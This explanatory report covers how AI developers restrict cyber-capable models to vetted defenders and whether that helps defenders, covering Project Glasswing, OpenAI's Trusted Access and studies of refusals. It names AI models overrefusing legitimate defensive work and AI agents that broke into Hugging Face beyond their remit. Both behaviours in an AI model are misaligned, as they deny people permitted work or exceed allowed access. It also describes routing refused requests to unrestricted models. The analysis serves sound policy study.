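# Whether AI models that help with defence but refuse offence give cyber defenders an advantage

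## Software flaws, exploits and models with restricted access

Differential access means shaping who can use a capable AI model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Two American AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, adopted it as their working policy in cybersecurity during 2026. Both companies block attack work on the public versions of their models and offer vetted access, which gives fuller use of a model to people and organisations whose identity and purpose the company has checked. The policy concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software well, so they can also find mistakes in it.

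### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that could let an attacker make the software do something its owner did not allow. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Many software mistakes are minor, but a serious one can let a stranger steal data or take over a machine.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) traces the history of a flaw that Google did not know about in V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs the program code in web pages. Flaws can remain unknown to a program's developers for decades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) cites a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had survived for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. Anyone who had found either flaw in those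 years could have exploited it. Attackers can also intervene while software is being developed, by slipping a malicious update or a tampered component into code that other programmers build on.

The V8 flaw came to light when OpenAI's researchers set a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to study the program. A great deal depends on who gets to a flaw first. A defender reports it, while an attacker keeps quiet and uses it. If attackers are already using a flaw when it becomes public, it is a zero-day. (Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about.)

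OpenAI's researchers confirmed the finding and then told Google privately. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder withholds the details while the software's maintainer works on a fix. The flaw remains open during that time, and attackers can learn of it through a leak or from a second, less scrupulous finder. Anthropic dealt with part of this problem in April 2026 by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the details of many unfixed flaws. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and publishing it lets Anthropic prove later what it knew on that date without revealing the details in the meantime.

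Google then wrote a patch, a software change that removes a vulnerability. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to learn where the mistake was. Disclosure, which makes a vulnerability public, usually comes with the patch and an identifier from a standard public list called CVE. The V8 flaw became CVE-2026-15903. Defenders need the disclosure to know what to update, but attackers read it too.

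From then on, attackers and defenders race, because a patch protects only those who install it. A browser on a home computer usually updates itself, but equipment in a hospital or a power station may have to wait until somebody can take it out of service. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that network and security companies can help in the meantime by adding filtering rules that blunt the likely attacks and by watching customers' systems for signs that someone is exploiting the flaw. Even so, according to CyberScoop, a joint report by three industry bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

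Discovery is therefore one stage among several, and a model that speeds up only discovery leaves more flaws waiting for the later stages. Anthropic had reached this view by June 2026, writing in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws its models find.

### Why finding a flaw serves both sides

Someone auditing a program and someone planning to break into it read the same code and look for the same mistakes, and differ only in what they do afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), which announced its plans for vetted access, that defensive and offensive work often rest on the same knowledge and techniques. Even an exploit has a defensive use. A maintainer with hundreds of incoming reports can use a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that a flaw can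 be exploited, to confirm that a report is real, and can run it again after the fix to check that it now fails.

Some tasks nonetheless clearly favour one side. Those that mostly help defenders include triage (sorting reports by whether they are real and how serious they are), patching, code review and detection engineering (writing the rules that spot an attack in a network's records). Those that mostly help attackers include building exploits that work against real targets, stealing passwords, and breaking into other people's networks and hiding there.

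Much professional security work falls between defence and offence. In a penetration test, a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission to learn how far a real intruder would get. Red teaming is a broader exercise of the same kind, in which a team imitates a particular adversary. OpenAI lists malware analysis, the study of malicious programs, under both defensive operations and authorised offensive testing. A penetration test would be a crime without the owner's permission, and a model cannot confirm that permission from the wording of a request.

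Evaluators measure models' offensive ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack. The results also depend on the model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. The same model can do much better with a good scaffold than with a poor one.

### Restricting the model and restricting the user

Developers can favour defenders over attackers in two ways, by limiting what a model will do for anyone and by limiting who may use it. Developers' measures against misuse are collectively called safeguards.

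The first limit on the model is refusal, in which the model declines a request because of its training or a separate filter blocks the exchange. OpenAI's 2025 plan adds further safeguards. Its systems monitor use for signs of attack work, and when something looks unsafe the company may block the output, send the request to a less capable model, or have staff review the account. Outside specialists also try to defeat the full set of safeguards so that OpenAI can find the gaps. OpenAI wrote that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses".

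The restrictions on a model can lie almost entirely in its training rather than in external filters. In August 2026, OpenAI published test results showing how many requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining several exploits or getting past a login, each of its models would carry out. Its general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with the external filters switched off for vetted users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the previous cybersecurity model. The test covers only offensive work, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary defensive requests are blocked.

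Developers can limit access by user because a request does not show who sent it or whether they have permission to do the work. The developer checks the person or organisation beforehand, asks what the work is, and then relaxes the model's refusals for them. In exchange, vetted users typically accept stricter account security and closer monitoring, and the developer can withdraw access if they break the rules.

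In August 2026 Anthropic added an arrangement that combines the two. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk arises when a user can steer a model directly. When a security product runs the model in the background, its customers receive only a suggested patch or an alert and cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic began running its own code-scanning product on a restricted model in this way, and started working with security companies to build the model into their products.

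All of these measures depend on the developer's control of the model. Users can reach a closed model only through services that its developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, check users and ban them. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then run and modify it. Its developer can train it to refuse, but cannot recall it or stop others from retraining it.

### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

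On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said this general-purpose model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not plan to release it to the public. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself; the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Members were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and promised to report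 publicly within 90 days.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations whose software is so widely relied on that a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA also received access. Demand for access far exceeded supply. A week after the expansion, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

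In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which made the abilities of its newest restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, broadly available but blocked cyber work that could help either attackers or defenders. An Anthropic product manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch, and that some legitimate security requests might also go to a different model. The US government then issued an export-control directive that suspended all access to both models. After the government approved, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.

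Anthropic's second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, originally let security professionals get fewer blocks on the company's less restricted Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic rebuilt it in three tiers and added the Mythos models to all of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms for each tier. Defense Access covers triage, malware analysis and incident response. It is open to individuals, such as volunteer maintainers of open-source software, with a paid account and a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, and is open only to organisations. Applicants need evidence such as testing certificates or published research, and in-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Specialized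 Access is for the few teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government and is moving the members of Project Glasswing into this tier.

Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It also warns that its models may still refuse to help approved users with permitted work. An earlier edition of the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) page says that, besides honesty and competence, Anthropic weighs the risk that somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and that it takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

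By December 2026 the restricted model was Claude Mythos 5.2 and the public one was Claude Fable 5.2. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but have different safeguards. In April an attacker could not reach Mythos Preview without breaking into Anthropic or one of its partners. By December anyone with an account could use the model behind Mythos 5.2 through Fable 5.2, so the policy now depends on Fable 5.2's safeguards instead of on keeping attackers away from the model.

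### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI instead started with a model that the public could already use and loosened the restrictions for vetted defenders. It launched the programme on 5 February 2026, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. By 7 May the programme had three levels. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders received the same model with fewer refusals for tasks such as triage, malware analysis and checking patches, but OpenAI still blocked requests to steal passwords or exploit other people's systems. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure received GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and red teaming. OpenAI had trained this first preview mainly to refuse fewer requests, and it was barely more skilled than GPT-5.5.

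The next cybersecurity model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did receive extra training in finding flaws and building exploits. OpenAI released it on 10 August and renamed the access levels for vetted users Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Only Red includes the cybersecurity models. OpenAI also let companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into their own security products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

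GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September as a public release. It was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyber capability, the level above High on its internal scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the rating to Astra's ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made the public version harder to talk out of its refusals and trained it to be stricter with users the company has flagged as high-risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity.

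On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that it went at first to a small number of approved customers because of the harm it could do in the wrong hands. OpenAI stresses in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. The company had reason to care about scope because that summer its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The risk with a permissive model therefore comes from its own conduct as well as from its users.

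The table shows the vetted levels at both companies in late 2026. The OpenAI entries are based on the company's help page, which lists the safeguards on each model.

| Level | Who can apply | Main work it covers | Newest models with reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Triage, malware analysis, incident response | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
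| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Triage, code review, malware analysis, incident response | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
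| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit validation, vulnerability research | GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

The companies differ most in how they treat defenders who work alone. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program can apply to Anthropic for its strongest model with some blocks lifted. If approved for Daybreak Blue, the same volunteer gets GPT-6.2 Astra with the same safeguards as the general public, and has to use an earlier model to get fewer refusals.

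### The question and three answers

Whether these arrangements give defenders an advantage depends partly on the lead, which is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one. It also depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. Even a long lead helps little if nobody installs the patches. If defenders can fix the worst flaws quickly and permanently, a short lead may be enough.

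Supporters of early access argue that defenders who get a capable model first can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything like it. Anthropic made this point in August when it wrote that Project Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time". Critics of refusals argue that safeguards block so much legitimate security work that they hamper defenders more than attackers. Others expect the advantage to erode because comparable models, some without safeguards, will soon reach attackers. Anthropic itself forecast in June 2026 that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

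## The case that early access gives defenders a head start

Supporters of early access want defenders to use their lead over attackers to remove flaws permanently. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has worked out the idea in detail. Its researchers coined the term "differential access" in a May 2025 report, almost a year before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

Ee and Kraprayoon returned to the subject after Glasswing began. *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) compares restricted access to a lockdown in a pandemic, which gives a country time to make and distribute vaccines before its hospitals fill up, though it cures nobody itself. In cybersecurity, they worry more about a growing backlog of unfixed flaws than about any single attack. They borrow the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability.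 Restricting a model lets defenders use that time.

Anthropic gave similar reasons for Project Glasswing. It wrote in April 2026 that only a few experts had been able to find and exploit serious flaws, but that AI had sharply reduced the cost and skill needed. It expected this capability to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use it safely. Its researchers worried most about exploitation, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

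In April Anthropic hoped to give defenders a "durable advantage", and in June it hoped for a "permanent advantage for defenders". Either would be more than a head start. A lead of months can have a lasting effect only if the work defenders do in that time stays done.

### From a stock of flaws to a lasting advantage

The argument starts from the flaws in the world's software, many of which nobody has found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the boldest claim about them: "The defects are finite". Mozilla gives two reasons. It builds its Firefox browser in modules so that people can reason about whether each one is correct, and Mythos Preview had found no flaw in Firefox that an elite human researcher could not have found. If future models find only more mistakes of the familiar kinds, there must eventually be none left to find.

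Mozilla cautions that programmers who rely heavily on AI may produce code too complex for people to understand, and that new flaws could then appear as fast as models find old ones. A permanent advantage therefore requires defenders to check new code before release as well as fix the flaws in old code.

Whoever searches first with a better tool finds the flaws first. Mozilla's searches with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one Firefox release, and its searches with an early version of a newer Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, led to 271 in a later release. The two searches may also have differed in effort, but the second found many flaws that earlier testing had missed.

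Those figures don't show how many of the 271 flaws attackers would have found. A patch hurts attackers only if they already knew about the flaw or would have discovered it. Attackers and defenders should find more of the same flaws as they adopt similar tools. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that as automated search spreads, more people will independently discover the same flaws, so a flaw that a government keeps secret for later use may lose much of its value.

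Once a user has installed the patch, no attacker can use the flaw against them, not even one who found it years ago. Patching helps even if defenders don't find every flaw, because each fix makes exploits a little more expensive. According to Mozilla, browser makers had long thought it unrealistic to eliminate exploits, and tried instead to make them so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them.

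In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. When fuzzers first came into large-scale use, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster, and the researchers agree that this happened. But fuzzers are now essential to protecting open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually too, but warn that attackers could gain first if developers release the models carelessly. They see early access as a way to secure the most important systems during the transition.

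The argument covers only attacks that depend on software flaws. The IAPS researchers' 2025 report reviewed five incidents and campaigns against critical infrastructure, including the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. Poor configuration, such as a missing second login check, was the main problem in all five, and three involved no major software vulnerability. Early access used only to hunt for flaws would have done little to prevent those three.

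### Matching access to the model and the defender

In their 2025 report, the IAPS researchers argued that when developers decide who may use a cyber-capable model, they ask what harm the capability could do but seldom ask whether particular defenders could use it safely. The researchers proposed three approaches, ranging from the most open to the most restrictive.

Under "promote access", a developer spreads a lower-risk capability as widely as possible. It might publish the model openly, offer discounts, or run early trials for security companies. Under "manage access", it checks users' identities and gives trusted users more access than the public. In the report's sample tiers, a major operating-system developer could use the model with minimal safeguards. A smaller security firm could use it to build a proof of concept but not to get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone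 else would get a version with safeguards against work that could help either attackers or defenders. "Deny by default" is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as a system that would give a criminal gang the abilities of a state, though even then the researchers wanted a few selected defenders to benefit.

The choice depends first on what the model can do. The researchers suggested using a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The scale runs from 0, for no cybersecurity skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. They would rate a model by its highest score across different kinds of task, so one that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. They use capability as a proxy for risk because risk also depends on attackers' motives, costs and alternatives, which are hard to estimate. A developer can also add safeguards that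 reduce what users can get from a model, and then release it more widely.

The researchers also rated organisations on criticality, meaning how much depends on them, and on maturity, meaning how well they protect their own systems and how readily they can adopt a new tool. The makers of major operating systems rate highly on both, and the report called them "keystone defenders". Many power and water companies are critical but lack the staff to adopt AI tools, while independent researchers are usually skilled but individually less critical. The report gave priority to the keystone defenders and the critical organisations that need help. Independent researchers came next, but they would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous, because they are numerous and hard to oversee.

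In general, the more capable the model, the more mature a defender must be to receive it. The researchers offered this as guidance rather than a fixed rule and illustrated it with four example schemes.

| Scheme | Approach | Who uses the model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote access | Many security vendors and start-ups | Build tools that spot intrusions and bad settings in systems such as power grids |
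| Authorisation for security researchers | Manage access | Many vetted independent and academic researchers | Find flaws and build proofs of concept, under monitoring |
| Rapid response force | Manage access | A small coalition of keystone defenders | Find and fix flaws in their own software, preferably before release |
| Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by default | Very few people at the developer or in government | Simulate attacks by a state and tell defenders what needs fixing |

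Ee and Kraprayoon liken Project Glasswing to the rapid response force. Their 2025 report named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as the sort of organisations that should join such a force, and all three became Glasswing partners. The access levels that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer to vetted security professionals are closer to the authorisation scheme. Anthropic also runs Mythos 5 in the background of security products, which resembles testing as a service because customers get only the results.

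The IAPS researchers accept that restricting access to a model delays its benefits, makes the developer's claims harder for outsiders to check, and creates a gap between organisations that have the model and those that don't. Very tight restriction also risks what the 2025 report called an "offensive overhang", in which attackers get a capability that most defenders still lack.

Ee and Kraprayoon mainly criticise Anthropic and OpenAI for concentrating on managing access and neglecting to promote it. They want governments to run something like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production. Governments would decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that work in places such as hospitals and water plants, and send engineers to install them. An American health agency already funds similar work through its UPGRADE programme, which is spending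 more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One of the programme's teams is building simulated hospitals to test the tools in.

### Five conditions for the argument

Early access pays off only if five things are true, each to a sufficient degree.

1. The developer can keep attackers out. Vetting and refusals have to work, and the model itself has to be secure. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, warn that limiting a powerful model to selected defenders makes it a valuable target. Its security then depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner organisation. Each new partner is another place from which somebody might steal access, so admitting more defenders makes this condition harder to meet.

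2. The right defenders get in. In June 2026 Axios reported that more than 200 companies and governments had access to Mythos Preview. That month Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A developer can partly make up the difference by choosing suppliers whose fixes reach many customers. Glasswing's launch partners mostly make office and internet software, however, and IAPS noted that the original membership seemed to leave out Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, whose equipment controls physical machinery. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt doubt that developers can choose well on their own, because governments hold the classified intelligence on what attackers are targeting.

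3. Those defenders can use the model. A hospital needs people who can supervise a new tool and fit it into systems that must keep running, and Ee and Kraprayoon stress that this ability takes time to build. Price matters too. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's estimate. In August Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, which helps with the price but doesn't supply staff.

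4. Software makers write patches, and users install them, before the lead runs out. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, according to Carlini and colleagues. Haste has its own dangers. A faulty update from CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024, so careful organisations test a patch before they install it.

5. Attackers do not get a comparable model sooner than expected. They could steal one, or use one that another developer releases without effective safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests within weeks of its announcement, as Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note, but the lead ends only when attackers can use such a model for their own purposes. Defenders cannot know that date in advance.

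A partial failure reduces the advantage but may not remove it. If a few attackers get past the safeguards, for example, defenders still gain against the rest. A later model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, so the advantage can be permanent only if serious flaws become scarce, as Mozilla expects, or if defenders keep getting each new generation of models first. Anthropic wrote in April that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months.

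### Subtracting the delays from the lead

The fourth condition lends itself to simple arithmetic. Before a fix protects anyone, a defender has to get access to the model, find the flaw, write a patch and get it installed. Subtracting the time for those four stages from the lead gives the margin:

margin = lead − (access + finding + fixing + installing)

A positive margin means the patch is in place before attackers have a comparable model. If the margin is negative, its size is the number of months attackers have such a model while the flaw is still open. All the numbers here are invented. The fast organisation is a browser maker whose product updates itself. The slow one is a water company that relies on an equipment supplier to find and fix flaws, and can install patches only during planned shutdowns.

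| Invented figures, in months | Browser maker | Water company and its supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 9 | 9 |
| Getting access | 1 | 4 |
| Finding the flaw | 1 | 2 |
| Fixing it | 1 | 3 |
| Installing the fix | 1 | 6 |
| Total delay | 4 | 15 |
| Margin | +5 | −6 |

The browser maker finishes with five months to spare. The water company is exposed for six months and would need a lead of more than 15 months to finish early.

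The slow figures are plausible. IAPS cites a survey by the security company TXOne Networks of 150 organisations about the systems that control industrial machinery. Only 15% applied patches monthly or more often, and in most sectors the usual interval was three months or longer. Some old equipment never gets a patch because its maker no longer supports it. Software makers can also be slow to write patches. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to a software maker and publishing the details.

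The example also shows why the IAPS researchers would start with suppliers. Suppose the water company's supplier gets early access and works as fast as the browser maker, so the patch is ready after three months instead of nine. The water company still takes six months to install it, but its margin rises from −6 to zero without any change on its part. The remaining delay is all installation, which better access to the model cannot shorten directly.

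To be safe by the end of the nine-month lead, an organisation must find a flaw early enough to fix it and install the fix. The browser maker needs two months for those stages, so it must find flaws by month seven. The water company and its original supplier need nine months, so they would have to find the flaw on the first day of the lead, before they have access to the model. If the lead were six months instead of nine, the browser maker would still have two months to spare, while the water company's exposure would grow to nine months.

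The arithmetic somewhat overstates the benefit of early access. It assumes that attackers cannot use a flaw until they have a comparable model, but a published patch shows them where to look. In the version with the fast supplier, the water company is exposed from month three until month nine to anyone who studies the patch. A margin of zero is therefore less safe than it sounds, and finding more flaws can leave an organisation that is slow to install patches worse off for a time. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues urge users to install updates faster and software makers to release them sooner.

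Attackers may fail, or never try, even when the margin is negative. Defenders have other protections, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders, unlike attackers, decide what systems to build and what code to run on them. A water company that cannot install a patch may still be able to disconnect the vulnerable machine from the internet.

### A slower defence: biology

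AI developers also restrict access to models that could help people misuse biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Ee and Kraprayoon expect the reasoning behind adaptation buffers to apply to biology as well, despite differences in speed and timing.

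Vetted access in the life sciences is at an earlier stage. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological requests models refuse, recommends limiting some sensitive material to verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work. It noted in July 2026 that nobody had yet systematically deployed the necessary checks for AI in biology. Anthropic now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which researchers can apply to use the advanced capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.2.

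A head start looks much less useful if the defence is a vaccine. Software makers can copy a finished patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed. The first Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took most of a year to be authorised and much longer to reach most of the world. The hypothetical nine-month lead would have ended, or nearly ended, before the first authorised dose.

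Ee and Kraprayoon cite China's experience with Covid-19 as a warning that a society can gain time from a long delay and still do too little with it. China kept the virus largely under control for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones and many elderly people were unvaccinated. When the restrictions ended, a devastating wave of deaths followed.

Biology also lacks an equivalent of the finite stock of flaws. A vaccine protects the people who take it against particular diseases, but it doesn't remove a weakness from every human body the way a patch removes one from every updated copy of a program. Early access would also have to support measures quicker than vaccines. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists proposals for privileged access to frontier models and for using AI to watch for new pathogens and screen people who want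 access to biological tools. Restrictions might provide useful time for that work, but the hope of fixing flaws permanently applies much less well to biology than to software.

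## The case that refusals hold defenders back

Developers rely largely on refusals to stop attackers from misusing public models. Critics argue that these refusals mostly stop defenders. Defenders tend to use commercial models and obey the terms of service, while an attacker can choose a model that does not refuse.

Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the security vendor Cisco, made this argument in August 2026. It uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction that refusals cause defenders. When a model declines to take apart a piece of malware, an analyst has to do it by hand, perhaps while the intruder is still in the network. Talos argues that attackers don't face this penalty. They don't need to trick a commercial model, because they can download a model with far fewer restrictions or strip the safety training out of another. Talos accepts that the penalty was justified while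 commercial models reasoned much better than the free ones. By August it thought most of this gap had closed, even as the newest commercial models came with tighter restrictions.

Talos wants each organisation to control the safeguards on the models it uses. One of its cheaper proposals is a gateway that detects a refusal and passes the request to a smaller, unrestricted model that the organisation controls. Security vendors can profit from selling such arrangements, but Talos's owner, Cisco, also benefits from restricted access through Project Glasswing and its work with OpenAI.

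### When safeguards block an investigation

The best-known case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff had to work out what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first gave the records to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines. They finished the analysis within hours, rather than the days it would usually take.

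*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI "czar", as writing that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security". It also quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its disclosure said that the case was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The disclosure advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, which also keeps passwords and attack data inside the organisation.

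The safeguards blocked a defender during an emergency. Talos says that switching models delayed the response, though Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost. Talos also says the intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model whose safeguards OpenAI had removed for a test, so no attacker had picked an unrestricted model to avoid refusals.

Safeguards interrupt routine work too. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is a complaint by a product engineer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to their own product. The tool found a flaw that one line of code would fix, but the safeguards stopped it before it made the change. ExtraHop, which sells threat detection, told TechTarget that many models refused to help its engineers look for signs of someone exploiting a known Windows flaw, and that one major model refused however they described the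 task.

### Refusals at a student defence competition

Individual complaints don't show how often refusals hinder defenders. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data. They analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Each conversation was one request and one response. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, all from 2024.

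The researchers used software to search the responses for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I can't help". They also meant the search to catch vague answers and advice to consult a professional. By this measure the models refused 12.2% of the requests, from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. The researchers then compared requests with and without any of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload". They made the same comparison for claims of authorisation, such as a student saying they were on the "blue team", the usual name for the defending side.

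| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| No attack-related word | 11.2% |
| At least one attack-related word | 30.5% |
| No claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| Claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Attack-related word and claim of authorisation | 50.0% |

The models refused requests with an attack-related word 2.72 times as often as requests without one. They refused most often on system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack. They refused 43.8% of those requests, compared with 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. They never refused log analysis, in which a defender searches a system's records for signs of trouble.

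Students who said they were authorised were refused more often than those who did not. When the researchers reworded these requests to remove the claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often pose as security researchers.

Attack-related words and claims of authorisation do not explain the refusals well. The researchers trained one program to predict refusals from these features and another to predict them from a numerical summary of each request's meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.572 and the second 0.827. The AI models seem to have reacted to how closely a whole request resembled a harmful one.

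Some of the figures are uncertain. Three of the researchers read a sample of 200 responses and judged 35% to be refusals, whereas the software had flagged 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper limits. The published percentages also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack-related word and that only about ten of those claimed authorisation as well, so the 50% figure for requests with both is based on about ten cases.

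The requests with attack-related words and those without were different requests, although the researchers call them "semantically equivalent". A request that mentions a payload may be for something riskier. Only the rewording test compared two versions of the same request. In the example the researchers print, a student wanted a program to try default passwords on every web application in a network. A human expert might also hesitate to help with that without knowing who was asking.

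The data include no requests from attackers, so they cannot show that refusals hinder defenders more than attackers. The researchers also don't report whether teams that met more refusals did worse in the competition. The models predate vetted access and the filters that developers use now. The study is good evidence that models in 2024 often failed to recognise defensive work that resembled an attack, but it doesn't measure how often current models make that mistake.

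### Why a request does not reveal its purpose

A defender who asks how a piece of malware stays on a machine after a restart needs the same answer as someone writing malware. Saying "I own this system" does little to show which of them is asking, because an attacker can type the same sentence. Attackers would routinely make the claim if models accepted it, but a model that treats it as suspicious leaves honest users worse off for telling the truth.

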